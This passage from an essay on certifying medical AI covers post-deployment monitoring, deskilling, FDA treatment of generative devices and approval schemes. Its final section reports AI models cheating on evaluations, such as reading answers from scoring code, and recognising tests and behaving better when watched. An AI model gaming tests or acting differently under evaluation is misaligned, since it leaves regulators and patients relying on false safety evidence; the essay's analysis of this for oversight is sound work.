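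Reports must then be based on what happens later instead of on users' suspicions. A screening programme can count the cancers that appear between screenings, as the MASAI researchers did, but this is slow. If the rate of these cancers rose by a fifth from MASAI's 1.55 per 1,000, a programme would need results from about 106,000 women to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. A programme that screens 50,000 women a year and follows each for two years would need more than four years to collect those results.

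A programme can get earlier warnings from the share of women the software flags or the share of images it rejects. A sudden change in either is a reason to investigate, but the software could keep flagging the same share of women while choosing the wrong ones.

### When treatment changes the outcome

Even complete records can mislead if clinicians act on a device's predictions. Suppose a model predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate. Out of 1,000 patients, 100 would deteriorate without extra care. The model flags 80 of these and 90 others. Staff start giving every flagged patient extra care, which prevents half of the deteriorations in that group.

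| | Before staff act on warnings | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 80 of 170 | 40 of 170 |
| Unflagged patients who deteriorate | 20 of 830 | 20 of 830 |
| Measured sensitivity | 80% | 67% |
| Share of warnings that prove right | 47% | 24% |

The model appears to have become much worse, though it has not changed and has spared 40 patients. If the manufacturer retrains it on the new records, it may learn that the patients it used to flag are fairly safe, much as the pneumonia model did with asthma.

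The opposite can happen when a prediction leads doctors to give less care. If a model predicts that a patient will die and doctors therefore withhold treatment, the death counts as a correct prediction. Van Amsterdam and colleagues showed in 2025 that a model can harm patients this way and still look accurate after deployment.

Clinicians' actions can also give a model clues. In 2024, Kamran and colleagues re-examined the Epic sepsis model and found an AUC of 0.87 when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. The AUC fell to 0.53 when they counted only predictions made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection. The model seems to have relied largely on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis.

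A hospital can avoid these problems by showing the warnings on some wards, chosen at random, and hiding them on others. It would then compare how many patients deteriorate in total in each group. In the example, that is 60 per 1,000 with the warnings and 100 per 1,000 without.

### Loss of skill

Using a device may also change the clinicians who are supposed to catch its errors. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied this at four Polish centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The software highlights possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The researchers compared examinations done without the software in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The share that found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

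The drop is unlikely to be chance, since the 95% interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, but loss of skill may not be the whole explanation. The centres performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the earlier one, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Examinations with AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the earlier 28.4%, which suggests that the patients or the working conditions had changed too. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. The study justifies measuring the effect in a randomised trial, but it doesn't establish how large the effect is.

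If the effect is real, it weakens the human backup and also means that clinicians, with whom regulators often compare a device, are no longer a fixed standard. In the Polish figures, a detection rate of 25.3% is below the doctors' rate before the software arrived but above their rate without it afterwards. A later device could therefore pass a comparison with doctors because the doctors had declined. Hospitals could guard against this by having doctors work without the software on randomly chosen days and recording the results, which would show whether their skills were holding up and how much the software still added.

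## Can the method cover a system with no fixed use?

Software that highlights growths in the bowel does one job, so a hospital can compare how many growths doctors find with it and without it. No single count covers everything a large language model can do, because it can suggest a diagnosis, draw up a treatment plan, write the letter to the patient and, if the hospital connects it to the ordering system, prescribe the drug.

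### What depends on the intended use

Under US law, software is a medical device only if someone intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or treating disease. The manufacturer's claims are the main evidence of that intent. A chatbot sold as an all-purpose assistant is therefore usually not a device, even if millions of people describe their symptoms to it. But the FDA does regulate a company that builds a diagnostic product on the same model.

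Once software counts as a device, almost every later step depends on its intended use. That use determines the risk class, the predicate device, the patients to include in testing and the reference standard. A change control plan can cover only specific changes that keep the device within its intended use.

FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing paper for the agency's advisers, explains why generative AI devices are hard to classify by intended use. If nobody is sure where a device's abilities end, the FDA may struggle to confirm its intended use and so to put it in a risk class. For example, a model that identifies tumour tissue on one kind of biopsy image might work on several other tissues. Its underlying foundation model, trained broadly so that others could adapt it, could also power a chatbot that discusses the pathology report.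 A generative device may also give different answers to the same question, whereas older AI devices are reproducible.

An assessor cannot test every use separately. Burden points out that people can combine tasks in arbitrary ways, such as solving an equation through poetry in Latin, and that the number of test cases needed rises exponentially with the number of ways tasks can vary. Suppose an assessor sorts a model's medical work by ten specialties, ten kinds of patient and ten kinds of task. By the rule of three, ruling out an error rate above 1% in each of the 1,000 combinations takes 300 error-free cases per combination, or 300,000 in total. If the assessor also distinguishes ten languages, ten lengths of conversation and ten sets of connected tools, the total is 300 million.

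### The same chatbot in four devices

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee first met in November 2024 to discuss generative AI in general. At the second meeting, in November 2025, the FDA asked the committee about a hypothetical chatbot that treats depression, and then about three wider uses of it. The FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025) summarises the answers.

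| Use | The committee's view |
|---|---|
| On prescription, for adults with major depression | Could widen access, but needs trials against something better than a waiting list |
| Without a prescription, for people already diagnosed | Only for mild cases, with evidence as strong as for supervised use |
| Diagnosing and treating depression without a clinician | Current systems can't reliably rule out other illnesses, judge severity or detect suicide risk |
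| Diagnosing and treating several conditions linked to sadness | The highest risk of all |

One underlying model might serve in all four rows, so the committee was ranking uses, as device regulation always has. Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth warned against tying approval too closely to one diagnosis, because patients often have several disorders at once. His chatbot, Therabot, had reduced symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders in a randomised trial. Diana Zuckerman, who heads the National Center for Health Research, argued that "wellness" apps can't be reliably separated from medical devices, because vulnerable people can move quickly from mild problems to a crisis.

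At the time, the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 AI devices, but none that used generative AI for mental health. Companies can stay outside the agency's review by making modest claims. MedTech Dive reports that Dexcom added a generative feature to its over-the-counter glucose sensors in 2024 and said the feature's wellness advice needed no FDA application. It also reports that the FDA exempted some further wellness features from device regulation in January 2026.

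### UpDoc

UpDoc, an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes manage their insulin, is the closest thing to an authorised device built on a language model. The law firm McGuireWoods reports that in June 2026 its maker described it as the first cleared software device in which patients interact directly with a large language model.

The FDA cleared the app on 23 December 2025. According to the documents published with the letter from the FDA (2025), patients can report their glucose, meals and symptoms by voice or chat, and the app works out insulin instructions from a treatment plan that a clinician has set. It doesn't interpret symptoms. If a patient reports a symptom that the plan doesn't cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

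The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc, an insulin calculator, never mentions a language model. The FDA compared UpDoc with an earlier calculator, d-Nav, and accepted software documentation and usability studies without a clinical study. Under UpDoc's change control plan, the company may add languages, new insulins and features such as carbohydrate counting, but every change must keep the dosing logic deterministic, meaning the same inputs always produce the same dose.

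This is a sensible way to certify a product with an unpredictable part, because the language model handles the conversation while readable rules determine the dose. Some risk remains, because if a patient says "118" and the app records 180, the rules will calculate the dose from the wrong number. But an assessor can test for that mistake by comparing what the app recorded with what the patient said.

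Other developers want the model to do more of the clinical work. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes two products, Cognita Chest X-Ray and Aidoc's First Read, that draft preliminary X-ray reports for a radiologist to review. In 2026 the FDA gave each product a "breakthrough" designation, which brings help with development and review but doesn't permit sale.

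### Examining software like a doctor

The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper covers more than monitoring after release. Its introductory web page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, stresses that the paper is not guidance and leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers.

In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) explains that the paper would rate a device's risk on two scales. The first is the harm that could follow from relying on a wrong answer. The second is what the software does, which ranges from giving information to directing someone's action, acting under supervision, and acting alone. A device can move along the second scale during a single conversation. According to Mondaq, the FDA is considering how to test whole conversations and whether advice to "talk to your doctor" makes an answer less directive.

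The FDA is considering a testing approach modelled on how doctors qualify. A device would first take reusable benchmark tests of knowledge, analysis and safe behaviour. Its manufacturer would then confirm the results clinically, for example with real patients' records, actors playing patients, or shadow use like the AI Clinician's.

The comparison with doctors is the best argument that certification can cover a system with no fixed use. A medical licence doesn't list the diseases its holder may treat. Examiners sample a candidate's knowledge, senior doctors supervise the first years of practice, and patients then trust the doctor with cases nobody tested.

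However, an exam taken by a person is informative partly because examiners know what people are like. Someone who can answer hard questions about drug interactions can almost certainly also tell when a question makes no sense. Anthony Becker, a military psychiatrist, told the advisory committee in 2025 that language models had outperformed physicians on licensing exams, yet failed to recognise impossible questions while expressing high confidence. Burden argues more generally that a test can be valid for the population it was designed for and misleading for another. He would rather measure capabilities than average scores. For a program that solves mazes, that means finding the largest maze it can reliably solve, instead of the percentage it solves in a set. In medicine, it might mean finding how many interacting illnesses a system can handle before it starts making mistakes. To build such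 a test, assessors must know what makes a case hard for the machine, which can differ from what makes it hard for people. The Go program KataGo, for example, failed in positions that novices find easy.

A licence also belongs to one person, whereas a supplier can replace a language model overnight with one that never sat the exam.

Lenz, a regulatory consultant, thinks the FDA has skipped a step. Manufacturers normally derive their acceptance criteria from a device's design requirements, and the paper doesn't discuss how to write those requirements for a product whose outputs vary. She also doubts that the agency will readily accept less evidence before sale in exchange for more monitoring afterwards, because it has offered to do this for other devices but been reluctant to follow through.

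Under the paper's approach, authorisation would still apply to the finished product. The supplier of a foundation model could file technical details with the FDA for device makers to refer to, but Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that this would not authorise the model for any use. Each device maker would still have to show that its own product is safe and effective.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supports the two scales in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), but warns that a framework that is too strict or too loose could delay patients' access. Its submission was one of hundreds, according to Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026). The head of the FDA's digital health centre has said the goal is formal guidance.

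### Approving the model itself

Some proposals would go further and require a government agency to approve the most powerful general-purpose models before anyone builds products on them. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes such a scheme for only the largest projects. A developer would need permission to begin a large training run and again to release the resulting model.

The main attraction is that the company has to produce evidence before the public is exposed, instead of the government having to prove harm afterwards. Until 1962, for example, US law didn't require companies to prove that a new drug worked, so they sold some ineffective drugs for years without finding out. Congress then required controlled studies, and by 1984 a review of older products had judged 1,051 of 3,443 ineffective.

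Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA's power over drugs, and Carson Ezell examined the idea in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They concluded that approval, simply copied from medicine, would fit frontier AI badly, for four reasons:

- The product is hard to define. A drug is one molecule, while developers keep retraining a model and connecting it to new tools.
- Nobody can list the possible harms or put probabilities on them, so a regulator can't set a margin as it would for deaths in a trial.
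- The harm can spread to people who never used the product.
- Several companies share the work of building, adapting and running a system, and any of them may introduce the fault.

Carpenter and Ezell don't reject approval altogether. They expect better tests, and experience with other kinds of AI regulation, to remove some of the obstacles.

Defining the product is probably manageable, since a regulator could approve a specified version and treat major retraining as a change. The lack of a fixed use is a harder problem. Drug regulators approve a medicine because its benefits in a stated use outweigh its harms, and the approval is little evidence about other uses. Doctors may still prescribe the drug for those uses, and in 2006 Radley and colleagues estimated that 21% of US prescriptions for 160 common drugs were for unapproved uses, mostly with little or no scientific support. Nearly every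 use of a general-purpose model would likewise be unapproved.

Supporters can reply that the agency would certify only that a model lacks certain dangerous abilities, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon, and not that it diagnoses well. That replaces the intended use with a list of forbidden ones, which at least makes testing possible. But the assessor then has to show that the model lacks these abilities even when users search for ways to bring them out. KataGo's weakness stayed hidden for years until researchers trained an adversary to look for it.

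### Auditors instead of an approving agency

Two state measures, Illinois SB 315 and California SB 813, rely on outside auditors instead. Under the California bill, as state senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, private bodies designated by the attorney general would have certified models. A certified developer would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over injury or property damage, but developers could still have sold uncertified models. A developer that chooses its own certifier has a reason to look for a lenient one, so much would have depended on how strictly the state supervised the certifiers.

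An audit of an AI company amounts to certification only if the auditor applies a standard that the company didn't write and the company can't release its model for a stated purpose without a favourable report. An auditor who confirms that the company followed its own safety plan has checked only the company's conduct, and the plan may be weak.

### When the system responds to the test

The evidence comes mainly from tests, whether an agency or an auditor does the checking. Medical testers can usually assume that a product doesn't respond to being tested. A tablet, for example, dissolves the same way in a trial as at home. But Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected the conditions of an official emissions test and reduced pollution only then. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers added that software deliberately,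 but a language model can learn to treat tests differently without anyone intending it.

An AI system can cheat on the tests used to measure it. METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, found in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 sometimes located the correct answer inside the scoring program and returned it instead of doing the calculation. Cheating also affects estimates of a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes in half of its attempts. When METR tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the cheating.

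Suppose that on 20-hour tasks, a model succeeds honestly in 40% of attempts, cheats in 30% and fails in 30%. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 40% and its horizon is shorter than 20 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70% and the horizon is longer. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the horizon was about a day and a half of work when cheating counted as failure and nearly seven weeks when it counted as success. More attempts would not close this gap, because it comes from the scoring rule. A regulator could decide in advance to count every cheat as a failure, which seems right for a safety test, but that works only if the assessor notices the cheating.

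A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. Needham and colleagues (2025) asked language models to tell test transcripts from real conversations. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that its Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being tested in about 13% of the conversations in an automated audit. That figure counts only the suspicions the model put into words. Both results are for models from 2025, and newer models may well be better at recognising tests.

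Recognising a test doesn't affect the result if the model behaves the same anyway. Anthropic checked whether a model did so by suppressing some of its internal activity associated with recognising tests, and the model then misbehaved somewhat more often. Suppose a model does something dangerous in 5% of the cases it takes to be real and never in those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 80% of tests, assessors will measure a failure rate of 1%, and a larger test would make that figure more precise without correcting it.

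Image readers and game programs don't raise this problem in the same form. If an image reader's trial uses the same cameras and kinds of patient as the clinic, nothing in the pictures marks them as a test. KataGo would have misjudged a ring of stones in a tournament just as it did against the adversary. But narrow systems can still exploit a flawed test by accident. Zech and colleagues found in 2018 that a network reading chest X-rays could identify an image's hospital more than 99% of the time, which helps it predict pneumonia if one hospital has more cases. A tester can expose that shortcut by using images from other hospitals. The same remedy is less reliable for a model that can tell from a case's wording that it was written as an exam question.

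Shadow use, one of the methods in the FDA's paper, avoids much of this problem for software that only gives advice. The model receives real patients' records as they arrive, so it has little to distinguish the trial from ordinary work. The method is less useful for software that acts. If the model orders a blood test, nobody takes the blood and no result comes back. The assessor can invent a result, but the model is then working in a simulation, which it may recognise.
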